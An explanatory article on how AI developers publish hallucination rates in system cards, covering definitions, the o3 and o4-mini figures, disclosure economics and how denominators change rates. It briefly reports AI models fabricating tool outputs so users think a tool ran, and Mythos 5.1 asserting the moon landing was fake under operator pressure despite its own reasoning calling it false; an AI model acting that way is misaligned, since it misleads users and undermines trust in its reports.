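# Publishing hallucination rates in AI system cards: how developers report model failures and what the figures are worth

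## What system cards and hallucination rates are

When AI developers release a new language model, they usually publish a document describing how they tested it, what risks they found and where it still fails. OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, call this document a system card. It may cover hallucination, the model's tendency to state falsehoods as fact, and some developers report how often this happens as a rate.

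In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-source model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. Each of those dates is a hallucination, the kind of error that a hallucination rate counts. A reply of "I don't know" would have been an abstention.

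A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. If a summary includes a detail that the original article lacks, that detail is unsupported, even if it happens to be true. Short stories don't count as hallucinations, and neither do guesses that the model labels as guesses. Definitions vary slightly. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, counts any false information that a language model outputs. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, counts only plausible falsehoods. An abstention is a reply in which the model gives no specific answer, such as saying it does not know.

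### Failures that look alike

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, from March 2023, distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. Open-domain hallucinations are confident false claims about the world. Closed-domain hallucinations occur when a model is told to use only the material provided but adds something that isn't there. Developers now make finer distinctions, but they report the results close together, so a reader who skims can easily confuse the score for one kind of failure with the score for another.

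The simplest kind of hallucination is a false claim about the world, such as a wrong date or an invented citation. Developers often measure this with a closed-book test, in which the model answers from its training alone, without web search or other tools. The score may be a poor guide to how well the same model does when it can search the web.

A model can also invent the contents of a file or the result of a tool. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes two sets of 500 prompts that test for this. (Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is on general release, while Mythos goes to vetted partners.) In one set, the user asks the model to run code, read a file or query a database, although it has no tool for doing so. Anthropic counts a hallucination if the model makes up an output and leads the user to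 think the tool ran. The prompts in the other set mention something that is missing, such as an attachment that was never included. Anthropic uses the term "input hallucination" for a related failure, in which the file is present but the model misreports it. These failures matter more than a wrong birthday to someone who asks an assistant to check a spreadsheet, and a general knowledge quiz does not detect them.

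Accepting a false premise is a separate kind of failure. Anthropic tests for it by asking about something fictitious in two ways, first directly ("Does X exist?") and then as though it exists ("How is X usually applied?"). The model gets credit only if it rejects the premise both times. If it denies that X exists but then explains how to apply it, the failure can't be due to a lack of knowledge, because the model answered the direct question correctly.

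Models also make statements that contradict what they themselves give as true. The standard test for this is MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge). Testers elicit what the model gives as true about a claim, then check whether it will assert the opposite under pressure from a user or from the operator's standing instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 wrote that the moon landing was fake when the operator's instructions called for it, although its own reasoning text identified the claim as false. MASK measures consistency rather than truth, so a model that gives the same wrong answer with and without pressure passes.

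A model can improve on one of these scores and get worse on another. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.1 misreported its inputs less than earlier models did, but it gave more wrong answers than Mythos 5 on closed-book questions and contradicted itself more under pressure. Whether it "hallucinates less than its predecessor" therefore depends on the measure.

### System cards and where they came from

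A system card is a document that a developer writes and publishes with a model, describing the model's tests, risks and known failures. It normally appears on the day of release, though the developer may revise it later. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day the model came out, and revised it on three later dates that month.

The contents of system cards have become fairly predictable. Anthropic's September card covers seven areas: the catastrophic risks named in the company's safety policy, cybersecurity, responses to harmful requests, the model's safety when it acts as an agent, alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its makers intend), the model's possible welfare, and capabilities. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and brought in outside evaluators for some. Factual hallucination takes up less than two pages of the alignment chapter.

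The system card goes back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which nine researchers, most of them at Google, presented at a conference in January 2019. They asked developers to release each trained model with a record of one or two pages. They argued that buyers and users could not learn how a model failed until it had failed on somebody. Commercial face-recognition systems, for example, were already in use when their disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women came to light. The researchers pointed out that makers of electronic components publish datasheets that give performance under different test conditions. Their template covered the model's intended uses, its training and evaluation data, the metrics and the reasons for choosing them, results for different groups of people, and caveats.

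The two example cards in that paper describe a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. An error rate is easy to define for models like these, since each has one task and a set of labelled examples to check it against. It is harder to define for a chatbot, which will attempt almost any question, because no list of questions represents them all. *EvalCards* (2025), a later proposal for reporting test results, notes that the original guidance predates general-purpose AI and has no dedicated place for safety evaluations. Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, examined ten published model cards alongside 26 sets of ethical guidelines. All ten cards described data and results. Explanations of what makes a model more or less accurate were scarce, although Mitchell and colleagues had given that subject its own section.

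*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) traces the change from "model" cards to "system" cards to Meta, which argued that describing the model alone leaves out too much because risk arises in the whole product, including its data and interface. Meta later published 22 system cards explaining, among other things, how Facebook and Instagram rank what people see. OpenAI adopted the idea for GPT-4 and said its card would often consider the whole system, including usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. Google's model cards and Microsoft's "Transparency Notes" contain similar material.

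The word "system" in "system card" can mislead readers about hallucination rates, which are measured on a model under test conditions. Anthropic ran its September honesty tests on Mythos 5.1, the version with fewer safeguards, and gave it no search tool for the factual questions. Most customers use Fable 5.1, often inside a product that can search the web, so readers have to infer how often the product hallucinates from the published rate.

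OpenAI's GPT-4 card made up more than half of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which was 98 pages long according to the blogger Willison's *Tuesday, 14th March 2023* (2023). Hallucination came first in the card's list of twelve risks. OpenAI warned that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because people who find a model reliable on subjects they know will start to trust it on subjects they don't. An improvement in the hallucination rate can therefore also make users less careful.

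Cards are now much longer than Mitchell's two pages. Fable 5's card has 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong whose author admits to skipping parts of the card. The same forum's review of the September card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, treats more than 200 pages as usual. If people who regularly review these documents have to skip parts of them, an ordinary customer is unlikely to find the two pages on factual errors, let alone the conditions attached to them.

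### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argue that models guess when they could abstain partly because of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns the patterns of a very large body of text. Those patterns teach a model to spell, but they don't help it work out a stranger's birthday. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, their theory predicts that a model fresh from pretraining will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to because of how tests are scored. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. Of ten popular benchmarks they looked at, nine gave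 no credit for "I don't know". A model that abstains when unsure will therefore rank below an otherwise identical one that always guesses, which encourages developers to train models to guess. Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers more than abstentions and stating the penalty in the question. For example, a test could tell the model to answer only when it is more than 90% confident, and score a right answer as one point, an abstention as zero, and a wrong answer as a loss of nine. Guessing would then break even on average at 90% confidence and lose points below it. They want mainstream tests to adopt this scoring, since adding another specialised hallucination test would have little effect while so many others reward guessing.

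The arithmetic of the scoring is hard to dispute, but how much it contributes to the hallucinations users meet is less certain. In OpenAI's post, an older model, o4-mini, slightly beat a newer one on accuracy while giving nearly three times as many wrong answers. This shows that an accuracy score can hide errors, but not that chasing accuracy scores caused them. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) comes closer to showing a cause. It reports that giving models a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training cut wrong answers without badly hurting performance, especially in larger models. Its main results concern mathematics problems, though, and it is not yet known whether the method carries over to everyday conversation. The explanation also suits developers, since it places much of the fault with tests the whole industry shares, even though each company is free to choose what it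 trains for.

In the birthday example, the prompt told DeepSeek-V3 to answer only if it knew, but it guessed anyway. Stating the stakes can help only if training has taught the model to act on them. The journal version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026), proposes "open rubric" tests to measure whether a model does this. These tests state the penalty for errors and check whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises. Anthropic has already taken a step in this direction. Because a model can raise its share of correct answers by guessing at everything, Anthropic also reports a net score, which subtracts the wrong answers from the right ones.

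### What a rate consists of

A hallucination rate is the number of false replies a model gives on a test, divided by a total. Someone has to choose the test (a set of questions or tasks), the grader who decides which replies are false, and the total used as the denominator.

Developers often build these tests from known failures, because easy questions reveal little about a strong model. Anthropic chose its prompts about missing tools from cases in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had hallucinated. For GPT-4, OpenAI started with real-world material that had been flagged as untrue. Such tests are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure the rate at which ordinary users encounter falsehoods, which may be far lower.

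The grader is usually an AI model, but can be a person. OpenAI used GPT-4 as one judge of GPT-4's closed-domain hallucinations. Grading by AI makes large tests affordable, but Kalai and colleagues warn that such graders occasionally mark a bluffed wrong answer as correct. Some replies are hard for any grader to classify. If DeepSeek-V3 had answered "sometime in autumn" when asked for Kalai's birthday, it would have been right without giving the date. The grader's instructions determine whether that counts as correct, wrong or an abstention, and with enough such replies, those instructions will affect the published rate.

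Developers can calculate wrong answers as a share of all the questions, of the questions the model tried to answer, or of those it did not get right. For long replies, they must also decide whether to count claims or whole replies, since one false claim on a page of accurate ones is a small fraction of the claims but makes the whole reply count as wrong. The same set of replies can yield very different percentages. A low rate also doesn't show that a model is useful. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator, which said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. A rate should be reported with the share of correct answers. In the hallucination section of the GPT-4 card, OpenAI wrote that the model scored 19 percentage points higher than its predecessor at avoiding open-domain hallucinations. It gave neither model's score there,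 so readers could not tell how often the new model was wrong.

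## Why publishing a failure rate can earn trust, and when it does not

On 16 April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini and reported that both hallucinated more often than an earlier model, o1. All three are reasoning models, which write long intermediate text to work through a problem before they reply. The results, which take up half a page of OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), come from two tests designed to provoke hallucinations. PersonQA covers publicly available facts about people, and SimpleQA has about 4,000 short factual questions on many subjects.

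| Test and model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 63% |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 92% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 84% |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 91% |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 100% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 99% |

OpenAI defined the hallucination rate only as "how often the model hallucinated", without saying whether it was a share of all questions or only of those attempted. It described both tests as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but if accuracy and hallucination rate were both shares of attempted questions, they would add up to 100%. For o1 on PersonQA, they add up to 63%. Both figures are most likely shares of all questions, which would mean that o3 attempted about 92% of PersonQA questions and o1 about 63%. Out of every 100 questions, o3 would then have given 12 more right answers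 than o1 and 17 more wrong ones.

On that reading, o3 was wrong in 36% of its attempts and o1 in 25%. OpenAI may instead have calculated accuracy on all questions but the hallucination rate only on attempted ones. In that case, o3 answered 88% of the questions and o1 56%, and errors per attempt roughly doubled, from 16% to 33%. Either way, o3 answered far more questions than o1, but it is less clear how much less reliable each answer became. A user would probably want to know that most, and OpenAI could have settled it by briefly stating which questions each rate covered.

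OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do badly, because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. It attributed o3's result to the model making "more claims overall", both accurate and inaccurate, but said more research was needed to understand the cause. The sums in the table fit the claim that o3 answers more often, but they don't explain why it had become so ready to answer. The incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe doesn't explain this either, since o1 presumably faced much the same incentive.

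### The headlines

TechCrunch reported the figures first, according to Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors*. By 21 April outlets in English, Korean, Chinese and Spanish had picked up the story. The OECD's machine-compiled list of the coverage, *OpenAI's New ChatGPT Models Show Elevated Hallucination Risks* (2025), includes a Futurism headline about OpenAI's "embarrassing problem" and several Korean headlines centred on the 48% figure.

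In May the New York Times published a longer article, which The Star reprinted as *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025). It reports near the top that newer systems had hallucination rates as high as 79% on one test. The figure is for o4-mini on SimpleQA, but the article names the model and the test only much further down and never mentions that the test is designed to provoke errors. OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila replied that hallucinations are not inherently more common in reasoning models and that the company was working to reduce the higher rates in o3 and o4-mini.

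Willison (2025), in *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, found the rise interesting but wasn't sure it deserved dozens of headlines. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had shared no further details of PersonQA. Without the questions, outsiders can't judge how much a rise from 16% to 33% matters. Techzine's article gives another reason not to be alarmed: GPT-4o, already in wide use, had scored 30% on the same test, so o3 was only slightly worse. But o3 also did worse than o1 on SimpleQA, by 7 points rather than 17, so the rise wasn't limited to one private test. The headlines were right that the new models had got worse on OpenAI's own tests, but misleading wherever they let readers think that a third, or four-fifths, of ordinary answers were false.

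### What a published rate can do for trust

The o3 figures did not make people trust OpenAI more, but the philosopher Onora O'Neill would reject that as the aim of disclosure. In *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, she separated trust from trustworthiness, because people can trust those who don't deserve it and withhold trust from those who do. She argued that people should aim to place trust well, which takes evidence that the other party is honest, competent and reliable. She doubted that transparency provides that evidence by itself, since it can end secrecy without ending deception. By her standard, the disclosure has worked when someone reads about PersonQA and stops using o3 for biographical facts, because that person has placed trust better than before.

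The most practical use of an error rate is deciding when to check an answer. Suppose a mistake takes an hour to fix and a check always catches it. At an error rate of 33%, checking an answer saves about 20 minutes on average, so any check that takes less time is worth doing. At 1%, it saves 36 seconds on average, and most checks take longer than that.

This arithmetic works only if the published rate is close to the rate in the user's own work. The article in The Star opens with a support bot at Cursor, which makes a programming tool. The bot told customers they could no longer use Cursor on more than one computer. There was no such policy, and some customers cancelled their accounts. Cursor could not have learned from a PersonQA score how often its bot would invent a rule.

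A bad figure is also some evidence of honesty, since a company that cared only about appearances would have left it out. The evidence is weaker if people would have noticed the omission. OpenAI had published PersonQA figures for GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o in February, two months before o3's, so reporters would have had reason to ask about a missing o3 figure. That makes the o3 disclosure slightly weaker evidence of honesty, but it is a good argument for publishing the same measure every time, because each published figure makes it more awkward to leave out the next.

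Having a series of figures also made the 33% rate newsworthy. On its own, the number would have meant little to anyone unfamiliar with PersonQA, but comparing it with o1's 16% showed a regression. OpenAI noted that it took its comparison figures from the latest versions of older models, so they may differ slightly from the figures it published at launch.

People can check a company's later claims against a figure it has published, provided the record doesn't change. When Willison copied out the hallucination section of OpenAI's card on 21 April 2025, it contained only PersonQA. The card now also has SimpleQA results, but it is still dated 16 April and the section doesn't mention the change. OpenAI's current web copy does mark a different section, on the models' reasoning text, as a later addition. It also gives the card's publication date as 1 March 2024, more than a year before the models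 came out. The extra results made the disclosure fuller, and the wrong date is probably a slip. But anyone who wants to know what OpenAI had disclosed in the first week has to rely on a copy made by someone else, such as Willison's.

### Reading silence

Companies might publish such figures without outside pressure. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods will end up disclosing it, because buyers will take silence as a sign of low quality.

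Suppose that five developers have error rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and that buyers know the five rates but not which developer has which. If none of them publishes, buyers expect 30% from each, so the developer at 10% gains by publishing. Buyers then expect an average of 35% from the other four, so the developers at 20% and 30% gain by publishing too. Buyers now expect an average of 45% from the last two, so the developer at 40% also publishes. Buyers can then infer that the only developer that hasn't published has the 50% rate.

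For this to work, buyers must know that every seller has a figure, and they must draw the right conclusion when a seller withholds it. Publishing must cost nothing, and buyers must be able to verify what they read. Hallucination rates don't meet these conditions well. A customer usually can't tell whether a developer ran a particular test, and nobody outside OpenAI can check a PersonQA score. There is also no single hallucination rate, so a developer that does badly on factual questions can publish a good score for summarising documents without appearing to withhold anything.

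People don't behave as the theory predicts, even in a laboratory experiment designed to match its assumptions. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), one player saw a secret number and chose whether to reveal it to another player, who then guessed it. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. The players who saw the numbers revealed favourable ones and withheld unfavourable ones. Many guessers weren't sceptical enough about the numbers they hadn't seen. On average, the players who withheld numbers had accurate beliefs about how guessers would react.

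The guessers made their mistake when they did not get repeated feedback. AI customers are mostly in that position, because a developer that leaves out a bad score seldom reveals it later. A column on VoxEU, an economics site, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what it means when information is withheld.

If disclosure were compulsory, companies could no longer stay silent, but they could still publish confusing reports. In *Complex Disclosure*, the same three economists required players to report truthfully but let them choose how complicated to make the report, for instance by turning one number into a long sum. Players chose a complex report more than half the time. This worked because readers made systematic mistakes, perhaps because they didn't suspect a motive for the complexity or overrated their ability to work out the number. A 300-page system card that gives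 a rate without defining the denominator will produce similar mistakes, whatever the company's motive. Length alone isn't suspicious, though, because a company that runs more tests will write more pages.

A developer that doesn't publish a failure rate may have reasons other than a bad result. Maricopa County in Arizona introduced voluntary hygiene grades for restaurants in 2011, and Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58% of the inspections that followed led to a grade being posted online. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to post their grades, but among those with an A, the better ones posted less often than the weaker ones. Bederson and colleagues think the best restaurants were showing that they didn't need the grade. A well-known AI developer could skip a test for the same reason, or because the test had become too easy to be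 informative.

### Restaurant grades and surgeons' report cards

Other industries have decades of experience with the effects of publication. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county passed an ordinance requiring restaurants to post a hygiene grade in the window. Inspectors had scored kitchens for years, but now customers could see the result. Some cities in the county took months to adopt the rule, and until then their restaurants could choose whether to display the grade.

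Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, examined inspections, sales tax records and hospital admissions from before and after restaurants began displaying hygiene grades. They found that the grades raised inspection scores by about 5%. Revenue had not responded to hygiene scores before the change, but afterward restaurants with an A earned 5% more on average than those with a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. Voluntary display worked almost as well as compulsory display, though Jin and Leslie warned that restaurants may have expected display to become compulsory.

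Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have adopted restaurant grades since the study appeared, and officials or commentators cited its finding about illness in 61% of the adoption debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. The three reproduced the result, but it disappeared when they extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009 and corrected the method. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began, and hospital admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994. The original method produced the same apparent benefit in Southern California counties that had not changed their grading.

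Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply under the same title, maintained that illness fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. They accepted that the fall is not significant relative to the rest of Southern California, which is the more informative comparison because the outbreak occurred in that region.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, but without the illness result, the higher scores may reflect inspectors becoming more lenient once a public grade was at stake, rather than cleaner kitchens. Jin and Leslie had considered this possibility and relied on the fall in illness to argue that kitchens really were cleaner. The Transparency Policy Project mentions research that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring by inspectors in New York.

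Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) describes a study by Melanie Firestone and Craig Hedberg, who found that after the city introduced grades, its rate of salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state. The timing is consistent with the grades having helped, but something else in the city might also have changed.

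A falling hallucination rate can mean that the model has become more accurate or that the grader has become more lenient. A rising restaurant hygiene score is ambiguous in the same way, but a county inspector assigns that score, whereas an AI developer usually chooses its own grader.

The evidence from surgery is more troubling. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass operations in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can see risks that databases don't record, and can improve their death rates by turning away the patients most likely to die.

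Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared elderly patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in the rest of the country from 1987 to 1994. They judged how ill patients were by their hospital costs and days in hospital during the previous year. After the report cards came in, bypass patients in the two states were 3.74% to 5.30% less ill than before, relative to bypass patients elsewhere. Heart attack patients as a whole showed no such change, so the difference came from who got the operation. In an earlier survey the paper cites, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards.

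Sicker patients did worse as a result. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, on a base of 9.4%. The evidence on deaths was mixed. Teaching hospitals, which Dranove and colleagues used as a stand-in for good ones, took on a sicker mix of heart attack patients, as should happen if people use the information. Healthier patients had more bypasses and did slightly better. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that, on balance, the report cards left patients and society worse off, at least in the short run.

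Several earlier studies credited New York's report cards with dramatic improvements, but they included only patients who had the operation. Dranove and colleagues followed everyone who had a heart attack, because surgeons couldn't choose who was in that group. The equivalent for a language model is to count every question it is asked, including those it declines to answer.

A model that abstains is somewhat like a surgeon who turns a patient away, except that the patient may miss an operation that would have helped, while a user who gets "I don't know" often misses only a wrong answer. Abstaining does harm when the model withholds right answers it could have given. That would lower its accuracy, a figure OpenAI did publish for o3. A developer that avoids hard cases by choosing easier questions is harder to catch, because outsiders can't compare this year's questions with last year's if the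 test is private.

### What users do with a stated accuracy

Even an honest, well-measured rate is useful only if people act on it. Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach tested whether people do in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019). They asked people to predict the outcomes of speed dates with the help of a model, and gave them different figures for its accuracy. People were more willing to change their prediction to match the model's when the stated accuracy was higher. The performance they then saw also affected their willingness to switch, and changed how much weight they gave the stated figure.

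So people do respond to a published number, at least in a simple task where they are shown it. That is encouraging for disclosure, but it also means an inflated accuracy rate will lead people to rely on a model too much until they have seen enough mistakes. With a chatbot, that could take a long time. People in the speed-dating task could learn how each date turned out, but someone who asks a chatbot about an obscure historical figure may never find out that the answer was wrong.

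More recent work on language models suggests that the wording of an answer affects how much users trust it, and may weaken the effect of any error rate they have read. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident without making the answers more accurate. People's estimates came closer to the model's actual accuracy when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's own confidence in each answer.

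Knowing a model's overall failure rate doesn't help a user identify which answers are wrong. A user who learns that a third of them are wrong will probably become more suspicious of them all, including the right ones. Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson observed something similar in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), an experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions or estimated quantities from images, then saw a language model's advice and answered again. The researchers tried three ways of discouraging blind reliance, including a disclaimer. These reduced reliance on bad advice but generally didn't make people better at judging when to follow the model.

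These experiments also make system cards look more effective than they are, because participants saw the information while they were making a decision. Customers can see a restaurant's hygiene grade in the window as they decide whether to eat there, but most ChatGPT users will never open the PDF that contained the PersonQA figures. Companies choosing a model for a product are best placed to use the figures, because they can compare several models and decide in advance how much human checking to pay for. Everyone else mostly learns the figures from journalists, who may leave out the test conditions, as the coverage of o3 showed.

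### Whether it is marketing

A sceptic could call all of this marketing. The developer chooses the test, the grader and the denominator, decides whether to publish, and writes the explanation of the figures. In the o3 card, OpenAI mentioned the additional accurate claims before the additional false ones. The disclosure led to a few weeks of awkward headlines about a product that many people buy for coding and mathematics, where the new models had improved. In return, a company that admits some faults gains a reputation for frankness, which makes the favourable claims in the same document easier to believe. If so, the admission is a sales technique, and it works best when customers will forgive the fault.

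There is probably some truth in this, and no published figure can rule it out, but a number published to persuade can still be accurate. Critics took their evidence from OpenAI's own figures, which were detailed enough for them to work out that o3 was attempting many more questions than o1. SimpleQA's questions are public, so a rival or a journalist can run that test and embarrass OpenAI if its results are wrong. Results from Vectara, a startup that measures how often models invent details when summarising news articles, also gave some outside support for the direction of the change. Vectara recorded 6.8% for o3, according to The Star, after OpenAI and Google had brought their rates down to 1% or 2%. It had no reason to protect OpenAI's account, though it sells AI tools to businesses and has interests of its own, and summarising an article is a different task from recalling facts about people.

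The sceptic's argument is stronger against good news than against bad. OpenAI had little to gain by exaggerating o3's failures, so it is reasonable to believe the PersonQA rate went up, even though nobody outside the company can check it. If OpenAI had announced a fall from 33% to 16%, using the same private test and undefined rate, readers would have had much less reason to believe its models were making fewer things up.

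## How a hallucination rate is calculated

OpenAI did not define the PersonQA rate. To calculate such a rate, a developer has to decide what denominator to use, which questions to ask, whether the model may search the web, whether to count claims or whole replies, and who or what judges that something is false. Each choice has reasonable alternatives, and switching between them can change the rate more than replacing the model does.

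### The questions

Short factual questions are the easiest to grade. SimpleQA, the public test in the o3 card, asks questions such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Wei, Nguyen and colleagues built the test at OpenAI and describe it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). It has 4,326 questions written by human annotators, each with a single answer that should not change over time. The researchers kept a question only if a second annotator independently gave the same answer. The annotators also checked replies from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and dropped the question unless at least one reply was wrong.

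The answer key also contains mistakes. When a third annotator answered 1,000 of the questions, Wei and colleagues traced 28 of the mismatches to faults in the test, such as ambiguous wording or reputable sources that disagree. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), from Google, also reports incorrect labels, an uneven mix of topics and redundant questions, and provides a cleaned set of 1,000 questions. A fault rate of about 3% hardly matters while models get half the questions wrong, but once they get nearly all of them right, many of the remaining "errors" may be faults in the test.

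Most people ask chatbots for more than a name or a date, and accuracy on short answers may not carry over to long ones. FActScore, a public set of prompts, tests long answers by asking for biographies. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had three systems write about 183 people who have Wikipedia pages, split the text into "atomic facts" (short statements that each carry one piece of information) and checked each fact against Wikipedia. The replies contained 26 to 41 facts on average. Wikipedia supported 58% of the facts from ChatGPT as it was then, but the figure ranged from 80% for widely mentioned people to 16% for the most obscure. A developer could therefore get almost any score in that range by choosing more or less famous subjects. Facts near the end of a biography were also less accurate than those near the beginning, which a test of one-line answers can't detect.

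LongFact is broader. Its questions, written by a language model, ask for detailed answers about particular things, such as people or places, or about broad concepts. The half about particular things has 38 topics, according to *FactAlign* (2024), a paper on training models to be more factual. *FactAlign* followed the usual practice of adding a line to each prompt asking for as many details and examples as possible. That gives the grader plenty to check, but few users ask for answers that way.

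A developer can test a model on real questions instead of artificial ones. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI tested its models on prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. The resulting rate is a better estimate than any quiz score of how often the product will be wrong in ordinary use, which is what customers want to know. However, the prompts are private, so nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the test, and they have no reference answers to grade against.

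Ordinary conversations also contain relatively few errors, so it takes a lot of grading to find enough errors to compare two models. OpenAI has since turned to conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error. It warned in the GPT-6 Astra card that error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in production. For that model, OpenAI measured whether the reply contained any error and whether it repeated the reported one.

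Testing on user-flagged conversations somewhat favours new models, a point that *GPT 5.5*, by the blogger thezvi, made about an earlier card. Suppose an old and a new model each get 10% of prompts wrong, but not the same prompts. If the developer keeps only the prompts the old model got wrong, the new one will seem far better, though neither is more accurate overall. Rerunning the old model removes some of this advantage, since it won't repeat every mistake, but it will still tend to do badly on prompts it got wrong before. Users also report only the errors they notice, so a model whose mistakes became harder to spot would not look worse on this test.

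### Web search on or off

Turning search on changes a closed-book test into a test of whether the model can find a good source and read it correctly. ChatGPT searches by default, but OpenAI noted in the GPT-5 card that many requests from developers who build on its models don't use browsing. OpenAI ran the LongFact and FActScore prompts with search on and with it off.

Search makes SimpleQA questions easy to look up, so the score is nearly useless for comparing strong models. Search does not make long answers reliable, however. Perplexity, one of three systems that Min and colleagues tested on writing biographies, had a search engine and could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page, but it scored 71.5%. One biography described a baseball player as the league's pitcher of the year instead of its pitcher of the week. Perplexity's score also fell sharply for obscure people.

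Whether the model can browse the web also affects grading. A model without web access may write that no reliable information about someone is available online. A grader with web access could find such information and count the sentence as false, even though it was effectively an "I don't know". For tests without browsing, OpenAI therefore told its grader to ignore claims about what the web contains.

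### The denominator

On a test like SimpleQA, each reply is correct, wrong or an abstention. Let C, W and A be their shares of all questions, so that C + W + A = 100%. Kalai and colleagues reported these shares for two small OpenAI models. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, C is 22%, W is 26% and A is 52%. For the older o4-mini, C is 24%, W is 75% and A is 1%.

| Measure | Formula | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
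|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | C | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong-answer rate | W | 26% | 75% |
| Error rate on attempted questions | W ÷ (C + W) | 54% | 76% |
| Error rate on questions not answered correctly | W ÷ (W + A) | 33% | 99% |
| Net score | C − W | −4 | −51 |

In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI listed the 26% and 75% as "hallucination rate" and left out the abstention rates. Since the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions add up to 100%, the hallucination rate in that card is the share of all questions answered wrongly. The rates in the o3 card, published four months earlier, are therefore more likely to have the same denominator.

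The wrong-answer rate is the simplest of these measures. Readers can use it to estimate how many false answers a model would give to 100 questions like those in the test, and they can compare it directly with accuracy. But a model can lower its rate by answering fewer questions, and readers can't tell from the rate alone whether that happened.

A user who already has an answer needs the error rate on attempted questions, which is the chance that the answer is wrong. The newer model looks much less impressive by this measure, because more than half of its answers are false. It attempted 48 of every 100 questions and got 26 wrong, 49 fewer than o4-mini. At o4-mini's error rate per attempt, it would have got about 36 wrong. So roughly 39 of the 49 fewer wrong answers come from answering fewer questions, and 10 from being right more often when it answers.

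However, gpt-5-thinking-mini seems to have abstained mostly on questions it would have gotten wrong. If o4-mini had skipped half of the questions at random, its accuracy would have dropped to about 12%, whereas gpt-5-thinking-mini skipped 52% and still got 22% of all the questions right. The comparison is rough because the two models don't know exactly the same things.

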